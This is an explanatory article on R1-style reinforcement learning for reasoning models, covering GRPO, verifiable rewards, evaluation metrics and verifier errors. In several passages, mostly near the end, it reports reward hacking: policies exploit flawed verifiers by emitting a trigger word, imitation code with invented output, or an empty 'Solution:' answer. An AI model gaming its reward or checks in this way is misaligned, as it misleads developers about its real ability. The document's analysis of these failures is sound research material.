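# Training language models to reason with R1-style reinforcement learning, and extending the method to images, video and sound

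## What R1-style reinforcement learning is and where it came from

R1-style reinforcement learning trains language models to solve problems by trial and error. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and the training algorithm makes successful attempts more likely and failures less likely. The name comes from DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 with an account of its training. The method needs problems whose answers a program can check, so it began with mathematics and programming. Researchers have since extended it to models that take images, video and sound as input.

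### Tokens, pretraining and imitation

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 100,000 tokens in DeepSeek's early-2024 tokenizer). Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process until the response is complete. Because the pick is partly random, the same prompt can produce different responses, and trial-and-error training depends on this variation.

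Most of what a model can do comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for R1, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A model at this stage, called a base model, can continue text plausibly but hasn't been specifically trained to answer questions. Developers usually then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they train the model to imitate good responses to a set of prompts. This works well, but the examples limit what the model learns. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) adds that the solutions people write often leave out the steps where they check and reconsider their work.

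A model checks and reconsiders its work in the chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its final answer. Each token becomes input for the tokens that follow, so the model can build on intermediate results it has written down. "Reasoning" is a technical term in this field. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, uses "reasoning model" for any model that outputs such an intermediate trace, and warns against taking "reasoning" literally.

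### One problem, from prompt to reward

For example, a training prompt might be "What is 17 × 24?", with an instruction to reason first and then put the answer in a box. The training software stores the reference answer, 408, but leaves it out of the prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy during training. In this example, the policy produces four rollouts.

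| Rollout | Chain of thought | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 68; 340 + 68 = 408 | 408 | 1 |
| 2 | 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 58; 340 + 58 = 398 | 398 | 0 |
| 3 | Arrives at 398, tries 24 × 10 + 24 × 7 = 240 + 168 = 408, corrects the slip | 408 | 1 |
| 4 | 17 × 20 = 350; 17 × 4 = 58; 350 + 58 = 408 | 408 | 1 |

The verifier, the program that checks the answers, extracts the boxed number, compares it with 408 and returns a reward of 1 or 0. The four rewards average 0.75, which serves as the baseline. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the baseline, so it is 0.25 for rollouts 1, 3 and 4 and -0.75 for rollout 2. (GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, also divides this difference by the spread of the group's rewards.) The update then raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts 1, 3 and 4 and lowers the probability of those in rollout 2. Training then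 continues with other questions.

Rollout 3 shows how this could teach reasoning. Nobody gave the policy an example of double-checking, but if rollouts that double-check end in the right answer more often, the updates will make double-checking more common.

Rollout 4 makes two mistakes that cancel out, so it receives the full reward. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed the R1 paper, raises a similar problem in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*: the reward goes to every token of a successful attempt, including dead ends, so a right answer is poor evidence that the written steps led to it. He adds that the model learns nothing from a question on which every attempt fails, since no rollout stands out from the others. The starting model therefore has to succeed at least occasionally.

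### Why a program does the checking

Reinforcement learning for language models is older than R1. The established form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Raschka describes in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. After SFT, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and human annotators rank them. Developers use the rankings to train a reward model, a second language model that outputs a single score. They then train the first model, called the policy, against those scores, usually with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far one update can move the policy. PPO also uses a value model, or critic, to estimate the eventual reward from a partial response. The procedure involves four large models in total, including a reference copy that keeps the policy from drifting too far.

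RLHF suits qualities such as tone and helpfulness, for which no answer key exists. But its reward model only approximates human judgement, so long training against it can produce responses that raise the reward without doing the task it was meant to measure, a problem called reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* documents a case in which the score from a learned model of helpfulness kept rising while the policy's results on Codeforces, a competitive-programming site, got worse. DeepSeek used no learned reward models for mathematics, code and logic.

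It used verifiable rewards, which come from checking a response against a reference answer or a test suite. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, gave the general approach its name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Such a check takes little compute and needs no human ranking. It is also harder to exploit than a model trained to predict human preferences, though a poorly designed check can still reward wrong answers.

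Mathematics and code came first because there were already automatic ways to check solutions. Exam and competition problems come with answers, algebra software can recognise when two expressions are equivalent, and test suites can check submitted code. DeepSeek kept mathematics problems that end in a number, an expression or an equation, and left out proofs because their correctness was hard to determine. It also helped that DeepSeek-V3-Base had been pretrained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so it could already produce plausible attempts from which training could select the better ones.

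### From DeepSeekMath to reasoning modes everywhere

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in February 2024, about a year before DeepSeek-R1. The researchers sampled 64 responses to each question and used the group's average reward as the baseline, which removed the need for PPO's value model. Their 7-billion-parameter model improved from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Unlike the later R1 method, theirs scored responses with a trained reward model and limited them to 1,024 tokens, which leaves little room to try an approach, abandon it and start again.

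On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning, and also rose with more computation spent on each question. On the 2024 AIME, an examination for strong American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. OpenAI did not publish the training algorithm, and it showed users a summary of each chain of thought instead of the raw text. Other laboratories now knew that large-scale reinforcement learning could improve reasoning, but not how OpenAI had done it.

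*Tulu 3* followed in November with a modest open version that used RLVR as the last stage, after SFT and preference training. In its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, that stage raised the MATH score from 59.9 to 67.3.

Then, in January 2025, two Chinese companies published full accounts within days of each other. DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning directly on the base model, without SFT. R1-Zero's AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during the run. DeepSeek also described R1, which went through several further stages and produced more readable output. Moonshot AI's *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) reported a similar approach that used a different update rule and included images as well as text in training. Kimi k1.5 is a vision-language model (VLM), which is a language model joined to an image encoder. The encoder is a network that converts pictures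 into a form the language model can process alongside text tokens. A VLM's output is text, so a verifier can check its final answer in the same way.

A revised version of the R1 paper appeared in *Nature* on 17 September 2025. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In response to the referees, DeepSeek described the model in less human terms and gave more detail about its training data. The exchanges with referees also addressed a suspicion, present since R1's release, that its ability came from copied OpenAI outputs. DeepSeek denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the base model's web text would have included some AI-written material. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not rule out copying entirely,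 but thought other laboratories' replications meant it was not needed to explain R1's ability. In the same report, Huan Sun of Ohio State University suggested that R1 may have influenced nearly all of that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models.

In July 2026 Raschka described reasoning models as a standard part of new releases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released that month, came in three sizes, each with five or six settings for how much the model reasons before answering.

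### What makes a method R1-style

A method is R1-style if it samples many rollouts for each question (16 in R1-Zero), uses their rewards to compute a shared baseline, and rewards the final answer but not the steps leading to it. R1-Zero also gave a format reward for placing the reasoning between designated markers, but it did not reward the content of that reasoning.

The third feature is the absence of a learned value model. Omitting it saves memory and compute, since a value model is usually about as large as the policy. *DeepSeek-R1* gives another reason, specific to long reasoning. The final reward is hard to predict from a partial response because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. For example, Rollout 3 in the table above looks like a failure until its last line.

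Finally, the policy can reason at length and in any form. R1-Zero's rollouts had no prescribed sequence of steps and could run to 32,768 tokens, or 65,536 late in training.

By this standard, DeepSeekMath is a forerunner, since it uses a group of rollouts but has a learned reward and short responses. Kimi k1.5 qualifies despite its different update rule. Nobody outside OpenAI can classify o1 with confidence. RLVR is a wider category that includes methods with a value model. For example, Raschka cites one team that got longer and better reasoning from ordinary PPO and a simple right-or-wrong reward. Leaving out the value model is therefore more a convenience than a necessity, and it is probably the least important of the four features to the result.

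### Pass@1, pass@k and majority voting

A model's answers vary from one sample to the next, so papers in this field score models on benchmarks using several measures, which are easy to confuse. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over the benchmark. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged in the same way. Majority voting samples many answers and grades only the most common one. With 64 samples, it is often called "cons@64", where "cons" is short for consensus.

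A hypothetical benchmark has two questions, with eight sampled answers to each. On question A, three samples are correct, two give the same wrong answer, and the other three each give a different wrong answer. On question B, one sample is correct and five give the same wrong answer.

| | Question A | Question B | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 37.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Pass@2 | 64% | 25% | 45% |
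| Pass@8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority vote of 8 | right | wrong | 50% |

Question A shows that voting can succeed even when most samples are wrong, as long as the wrong answers differ from one another. On question B, the wrong samples give the same answer, and voting makes that mistake permanent.

The pass@2 figures come from a formula in Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. With n samples of which c are correct, pass@k for one question is

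$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the probability that k answers drawn from the n are all wrong. For question B it is 21/28, so the probability that at least one is correct is 25%. Using the observed success rate to compute 1 − (1 − 1/8)² instead gives about 23%, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased.

Large values of k can make a weak model look strong. Codex, the programming model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of their problems with one sample each and 70.2% when one correct sample out of 100 was enough. On one of their example problems, each sample had a 0.5% chance of being correct, so 100 samples would include a correct one about 39% of the time. Making use of that correct sample requires a way to recognise it, such as a test suite. Majority voting needs no answer key, so it also works on unsolved questions, as long as the answers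 are short enough to compare. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74% on the 2024 AIME with a single sample and 83% with a majority vote among 64.

Training can also improve one measure without improving another. Shao and colleagues found that their model's majority-vote accuracy rose after reinforcement learning, but its pass@k did not.

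## Choosing the starting model, and whether to show it examples first

Since a policy learns nothing from a question on which every rollout fails, the choice of starting model depends partly on how often that will happen. (A question that every rollout answers correctly contributes nothing either.) A policy that solves a question with probability p will produce at least one success in 16 rollouts, the number R1-Zero used, with probability

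$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

This comes to 81% when p is 10%, 15% when p is 1%, and 1.6% when p is 0.1%. R1-Zero trained on 32 questions per step. If the policy solved each one only once in a thousand attempts, a useful group would appear about once every two steps.

### When every attempt fails

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied this failure on a small puzzle in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*. The model receives a list of links between numbered points that form a star with ten branches of ten points each. It must write out the path from the centre to a given tip. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba (the B stands for billion parameters), and it never found a path. As expected, a variant of GRPO made no progress. Three methods meant to cope with rare rewards also failed.

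One of them, VinePPO, credits individual steps by generating new continuations from the middle of a response and counting how many succeed. If none succeed, every step gets a value of zero. Another method uses a second model to write the continuations. When that model could solve 65% of the puzzles, about half the steps received a nonzero advantage, but the policy's responses often degenerated into repeated characters and its success rate stayed at zero. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the two models were too different for the signal to help. All four methods worked on a three-branch puzzle that the starting model could solve about 20% of the time.

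The model learned the ten-branch puzzle from plain right-or-wrong rewards when half the training set consisted of easier puzzles, with five branches of five points each. But the easier puzzles had to require the same skill. When the training set included two-branch puzzles, the model often tried two branches and then committed to an answer. When the branches were only two points long, it learned to look the answer up in the list and showed no sign of backing out of a wrong branch.

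Whether training problems are too hard depends on the model. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, trained two 7B models on the harder levels of the MATH benchmark. Mistral-7B produced longer and longer responses without becoming more accurate. Qwen-2.5-7B did better when trained on these problems than on easier ones.

### Does the model have to be large?

DeepSeek's engineers met this limit in their first attempts, which they describe in the supplement to the *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025). They began with a 7B model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and their responses grew longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate. Models with 32B, 230B and 671B parameters improved substantially,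 and DeepSeek advises anyone testing reinforcement learning from a base model to use a large one.

The same supplement reports that Qwen2-Math-7B scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025 after about 10,000 updates, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek chose this model because it came out in August 2024, a month before o1, and so could not have learned from o1's reasoning.

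DeepSeek doesn't explain how the two results fit together, but they are compatible. Qwen2-Math is a mathematics specialist, and DeepSeek doesn't name the 7B model that failed. AIME is also so hard that a weak model can get much better at ordinary mathematics without raising its AIME score. Zeng and colleagues demonstrated this when they applied zero RL (reinforcement learning on a base model with no SFT first) to ten models, using the same settings and about 8,000 problems from MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

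| Base model | Average of six mathematics benchmarks, before and after (%) | AIME 2024, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-v0.1-7B | 5.3 → 18.6 | 0.0 → 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 → 22.0 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 → 29.2 | 0.0 → 0.6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 → 49.6 | 0.5 → 13.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 12.1 → 20.9 | 0.3 → 0.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 18.5 → 36.1 | 0.1 → 4.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.3 → 55.2 | 0.3 → 15.6 |
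| Qwen-2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 → 59.5 | 8.6 → 24.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 43.2 → 56.8 | 3.4 → 14.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 45.9 → 61.9 | 4.5 → 27.2 |

The AIME column, which averages 32 samples per problem, is the cleaner comparison because the other benchmarks used different sampling settings before and after training. The three 7B and 8B models from outside the Qwen family at least doubled their average scores but still solved under 1% of AIME. Judging them by AIME, as DeepSeek judged its early models, would have missed these gains. Qwen-2.5-Math-7B scored close to a general model more than four times its size. A small model can therefore gain from reinforcement learning if its pretraining has prepared it, though a larger one usually reaches higher scores. DeepSeek's long run on Qwen2.5-32B reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, about twice the score of Qwen2-Math-7B.

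Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, kept the model's size fixed and varied its pretraining. Reinforcement learning raised the average score of Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B model on five mathematics benchmarks from 3.3% to only 6.8%. After extra pretraining on mathematical web text, reinforcement learning raised the score from 6.0% to 14.8%. After a further round of pretraining on questions joined to their answers, it raised the score from 0.1% to 20.7%.

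That last model had the worst score before reinforcement learning and the best one after it, so a single benchmark score is a poor way to choose a starting model. Pass@8 is more useful because it measures how often eight attempts at a question include a correct answer that training can reinforce. By that measure, all six base models that Liu and colleagues tested were ready for training, and the Qwen2.5 models did best, better even than the far larger DeepSeek-V3-Base.

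Qwen's head start may come from its pretraining data. Base models usually need a prompt template, a fixed wording around the question, before they will answer it instead of continuing the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher without one, averaging 38.2% on the bare question, compared with 26.5% with Alibaba's template and 0.0% with R1's. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained these models on questions joined to answers. If so, the models had already been through something close to SFT, and some of the improvement in "zero" RL experiments on Qwen is accuracy regained after an unsuitable template had lowered it.

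### The habits that training builds on

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, looked for a more specific cause. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B started with similarly low scores, but after the same 250 steps of PPO, Qwen scored about 60% and Llama about 30%.

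The researchers examined the responses for four habits:

- verification, or checking a result;
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that isn't working;
- setting subgoals;
- backward chaining, or working back from the target.

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four reasoning behaviors more often than Llama. As Qwen improved during training, it verified its work and backtracked more often, while Llama did little of either throughout. Using a larger Llama model didn't eliminate the difference, since even Llama-3.1-70B rarely backtracked.

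To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that displayed them, written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen. When the examples were the same length but had placeholder text instead of reasoning, Llama stayed at 30–35%, so training on longer responses was not enough. Most surprisingly, examples that displayed the habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

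Reinforcement learning strengthened Llama's backtracking and verification but largely removed the other two habits. That makes sense for Countdown, where the model has to try combinations and discard the bad ones, but other tasks may favour other habits. To avoid relying on examples tailored to the game, the researchers also continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text, selected for the four habits and rewritten as questions, thoughts and answers. This version matched Qwen too. Training on a control set with the same format but few of the habits brought little improvement.

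The experiments are good evidence that the habits caused the gain on this game, but they don't show that a model must use them often from the start. In the *SimpleRL-Zoo* runs, Mistral-Small-24B began with almost no verification or backtracking and acquired both. Habits that are rare at the start may be enough if the model is capable and the problems suit it.

### How much pretraining is enough

These comparisons are hard to interpret because nobody outside the companies knows exactly what is in a commercial model's pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training their own 100-million-parameter models entirely on generated arithmetic problems. They controlled how many operations each problem needed and what story surrounded it, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a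 school. They counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was also correct.

In one experiment, pretraining covered problems of 2 to 20 operations set in one kind of story, plus a varying share of two-operation problems set in another. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds at all lengths. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the skill did not carry over to it. At 1%, the skill carried over even to 20-operation problems, although pretraining had included only two-operation problems of that kind.

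Zhang and colleagues also tested mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning that keeps the next-token objective but narrows the data to the kind of problem used in reinforcement learning. They tried different ways of splitting a fixed amount of compute between the two stages. By their estimate, one reinforcement-learning problem with six rollouts takes about as much compute as 20,000 tokens of mid-training. On problems slightly harder than those in pretraining, mostly mid-training with a little reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1. On much harder problems, it was better to use about 80% of the compute for reinforcement learning and the rest for mid-training, a combination that beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

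The 1% threshold was found with tiny models on artificial problems, and there is no reason to expect the same figure elsewhere. But the results on Llama are consistent with the broader pattern that pretraining has to supply the basic operations before reinforcement learning can combine them.

### The dispute over the "aha moment"

DeepSeek presented R1-Zero's self-correction as something the model developed through reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* reproduces a response from partway through training in which the model breaks off an algebra solution, writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and starts again. DeepSeek also counted how often the model used ten words associated with reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that the count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between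 steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

These counts are weaker evidence than they look. The list includes "but" and "however", and longer responses contain more words of every kind. On 500 MATH questions, Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's correct responses were about eight times as long as the base model's. If responses grew at a similar rate during training, the reflective words became no more common per line of text. The spike in "wait" also falls close to step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length and both length and accuracy jumped. The higher limit may have contributed to the spike, but length alone is unlikely to explain it, since "wait" was nearly absent before.

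Liu and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1-Zero's starting point, on the same questions and found that it already reflected on its work, sometimes with the words "Aha" and "wait". One response includes "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often, so training did increase the behaviour.

The base model could have picked it up from several places. DeepSeek's *Nature* supplement says the pretraining data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that DeepSeek did not deliberately add synthetic text. Some of those pages contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek accepts that its model may have learned from them indirectly. The model's knowledge cutoff is July 2024, before o1 came out, so o1's reasoning is an unlikely source. Older OpenAI models and human writers are still possible sources, and DeepSeek says the mathematics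 and code in the data included many worked solutions.

Zeng and colleagues' wider comparison suggests that whether reflection emerges during training depends on the base model. They had GPT-4o label the responses because they found that keywords were a poor measure of reflection. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from almost 0% of responses to about 50%, which looks like the emergence DeepSeek described. Qwen-2.5-7B and 32B showed these behaviors from the start, and the rates barely changed even though accuracy rose. Most attempts to reproduce R1-Zero used Qwen, which made an aha moment hard to observe.

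It is also unclear how much reflection helps a trained model. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 R1-Zero responses to each question and compared those that contained reflection with those that didn't. On nearly half the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate. Reflection could still be useful, because a model may reflect most when its first attempt has gone wrong, and reflecting could help it find solutions during training.

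### Zero RL or a cold start

The alternative to zero RL is a cold start, a short round of SFT on reasoning examples before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without a cold start and R1 with one. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, training R1-Zero cost $202,000, creating the SFT data for R1 cost $10,000, and training R1 cost $82,000. These figures exclude the cost of the base model. R1's first examples were edited responses from R1-Zero, so R1 depended on the more expensive run and the figures don't show that a cold start is cheaper. A team without a model like R1-Zero has to write its own examples or take them from someone else's model.

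DeepSeek says it added the cold start for mainly "product-driven" reasons. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and users preferred reasoning in a natural first-person voice. DeepSeek warns in the supplement that this voice is engineered, so users may trust it more than they should.

The effect of a cold start on accuracy depends on the examples. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short, high-quality solutions before reinforcement learning. The model started with a higher score than the untouched base model but ended with a lower one, and it checked its work less. Fine-tuning for 500 steps did more damage than fine-tuning for 100. Similarly, when Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on examples with empty reasoning, it stopped exploring the habits it had started with. Fine-tuning Llama on their examples of checking and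 backtracking had the opposite effect. A cold start should therefore show the model how to search for an answer. Solutions that go straight to the result are a bad choice, even if they are all correct.

Zero RL suits a strong base model that already solves a fair share of the training questions within 8 or 16 samples, particularly if nobody needs to read the reasoning. It is also better for testing what reinforcement learning itself contributes, because SFT examples would make that effect harder to isolate. The reward does have to tolerate some badly formatted answers. When Zeng and colleagues penalised responses that didn't put the answer in a box, Llama-3.1-8B's training collapsed, because the model often failed to follow the format even when its answer was right.

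If the base model hardly ever succeeds, the simplest remedy to try is to train on easier problems of the same kind. Mid-training makes more sense when the model lacks the underlying mathematics, and a cold start when it knows the mathematics but stops after one attempt. For a product that shows its reasoning to users, a cold start is worthwhile even with a strong base model.

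## Collecting problems and checking answers

Once developers have a starting model, they need questions for it to attempt and a way to check its answers. They don't need worked solutions, since the model writes its own. Training reinforces whatever earns a reward, so errors in checking affect what the model learns.

### What R1 trained on

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* lists five kinds of prompt, all in Chinese or English.

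| Kind | Prompts | Required output | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Number, expression or equation | Match with a reference answer |
| Code | 17,000 | Program or bug fix | Test suite |
| Science | 22,000 | One of four to eight options | Match with the correct option |
| Logic | 15,000 | Option or number | Match with a reference answer |
| General | 66,000 | Free text | Two learned reward models |

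The counts differ in the accompanying text, which adds 8,000 bug fixes to the 17,000 code problems and 12,000 harmlessness prompts to the 66,000 general ones. The math problems range from regional contests to international Olympiads. Each bug fix comes from a real issue on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and includes a description, the faulty code and tests that the code fails. Some of the logic problems, such as ciphers and arithmetic puzzles, are synthetic.

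DeepSeek left out proofs, which have no final answer to compare with a reference. Formal languages such as Lean offer a partial solution, since a program can check every step of a proof written in them. However, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, points out that Lean confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. That statement may be a bad translation of the original problem.

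Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to check, but a policy that guesses among four options receives the full reward a quarter of the time. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on training by writing three sets of problems on the same subjects: one with multiple-choice answers, one with numerical answers, and one whose answers were mathematical objects such as matrices or inequalities. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on each set separately. Its average score across mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 13.3% to 25.2% with multiple choice, 31.2% with numbers and 31.8% with objects. The model trained on multiple choice did worse even on multiple-choice tests. This result comes from one small model, but it suggests that developers should remove the options wherever a verifier can check a free-form answer.

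### From a response to a reward

R1-Zero receives an accuracy reward when its final answer is right and a format reward when it places its reasoning between markers, which makes responses easier to process.

Before comparing a mathematical answer with the reference, the verifier normalises it by removing characters that don't affect its meaning, such as extra spaces or a trailing full stop. A plain text comparison would still treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different, so many verifiers use numerical tolerances or algebra software. DeepSeek used SymPy, a free algebra library, to check the mathematics solutions it selected for R1's cold start.

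Coding problems need hidden tests, because a program could pass the examples in the problem by printing their expected outputs. The tests also need large inputs, so that correct but slow programs fail. Competition sites don't publish their full test suites. For 7,655 problems from two such sites, DeepSeek had its earlier model DeepSeek-V2.5 write programs that generate test inputs. DeepSeek then ran known correct submissions and discarded any test they failed. From the remaining tests, it chose those that exposed flaws in known incorrect submissions.

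### How often verifiers make mistakes

A verifier can reject a correct answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). Rule-based verifiers mostly produce false negatives. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, at least 99% of the mathematics answers these verifiers accepted were correct, but they rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers. In another study, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

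A verifier's settings greatly affect which answers it accepts. Four configurations of widely used mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) traces most of the errors it measured to normalisation and describes them as largely trivial to fix. False positives are rarer in these checkers, but one configuration accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

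Code verifiers can accept wrong programs or reject correct ones. *ScaleBox* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine 34,757 programming problems, and the model classified 14.57% as unsuitable for exact comparison of outputs. Most of these had several valid outputs, for example when any shortest path through a network is acceptable, and the rest needed a numerical tolerance. On these problems, exact comparison rejected 59% of the reference solutions.

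The researchers then had language models write a checking program for each such problem. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 1,200 problems whose reference solutions had failed exact comparison, the new checkers raised its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, from 27.2% to 33.2%. On the full set of 26,000 problems, the improvement was only one to two points. In a test on 27 hard problems, the checkers accepted 12% to 16% of incorrect programs, depending on which model wrote the checkers.

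Weak test suites cause false positives too. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers searched for faulty bug fixes that still passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. They found one for 28.5% of the tasks they sampled. Replacing the tests doesn't always help, since 61.9% of a language model's replacement tests rejected the correct fix.

### Which problems to keep

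Training needs questions that the policy solves on some attempts but not all, so developers also select by difficulty. If the policy solves a question with probability p, a group of 16 contains at least one success and one failure with probability

$$1-p^{16}-(1-p)^{16}$$

This is almost 100% when p is 50%, 81% when p is 90%, and 15% when p is 99%. A developer can estimate p by sampling the starting model several times on each question, then drop the questions the model always or never solves.

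The estimates go out of date as the model improves during training. R1-Zero's accuracy on the three easiest levels of MATH quickly reached 90% to 95%, while on the hardest level it climbed from about 55% to 90%. Some training algorithms therefore discard groups of answers that all receive the same reward as they appear.

A question that the model never solves may also be broken. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, the programming benchmark introduced by Chen and colleagues, were wrong. They also cite a model-based verifier that rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Selecting difficult problems therefore tends to select verifier errors too, and reading a sample of the unsolved questions can show whether the model is at fault.

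Developers also have to keep benchmark questions out of the training data. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a 10-gram (ten consecutive units, such as words) with an evaluation question or its solution. In mathematics alone, this removed about six million texts from the pretraining data. DeepSeek also took its mathematics problems for reinforcement learning only from competitions held before 2023. Reworded questions can still get through the 10-gram filter, and DeepSeek acknowledges that benchmarks released before 2024 may have leaked into its data.

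### What each kind of error does to training

Suppose that the correct answer is 1/2 and the policy produces four rollouts. The table shows each rollout's advantage under three verifiers.

| Final answer | Accurate verifier | Verifier that rejects "0.5" | Verifier that accepts "Solution:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | +0.50 | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| 0.5 | +0.50 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| 1/3 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
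| "Solution:" and nothing else | −0.50 | −0.25 | +0.25 |

The false negative makes a correct response less likely, but the policy can avoid the error by writing fractions. The false positive is more dangerous because the empty response is reinforced as much as the correct ones and would be marked correct on every question. If all four rollouts eventually consist of "Solution:", they all earn 1, every advantage is zero, and nothing in the training pushes the policy back towards solving problems.

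Random errors are less harmful because the policy can't learn to trigger them. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and ρ⁻ the share of correct answers that it rejects. A correct answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺, so the difference is

$$J = 1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-}$$

If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, J is 0.7, and the gap in average reward between correct and wrong answers is 70% of what it would be with a perfect checker. Learning should slow as J approaches zero and favor wrong answers when J is negative.

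Models differ in how well they tolerate such noise. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes J equal to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, compared with 75.9% without the noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers flipped just 30%, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

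Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effects of verifier errors that a policy can learn to trigger or avoid. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and planted one kind of error at a time in an otherwise accurate verifier. When the verifier rejected correct answers that used a common mathematical notation, the policy stopped using the notation and eventually caught up with normal training. When the verifier accepted answers that were close but wrong, almost every rollout earned a reward by about step 50, and progress stalled.

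Some runs used a verifier that accepted any response containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy began its responses with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but it stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the policy wrote imitation code followed by an invented output. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, final accuracy was 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with an accurate verifier.

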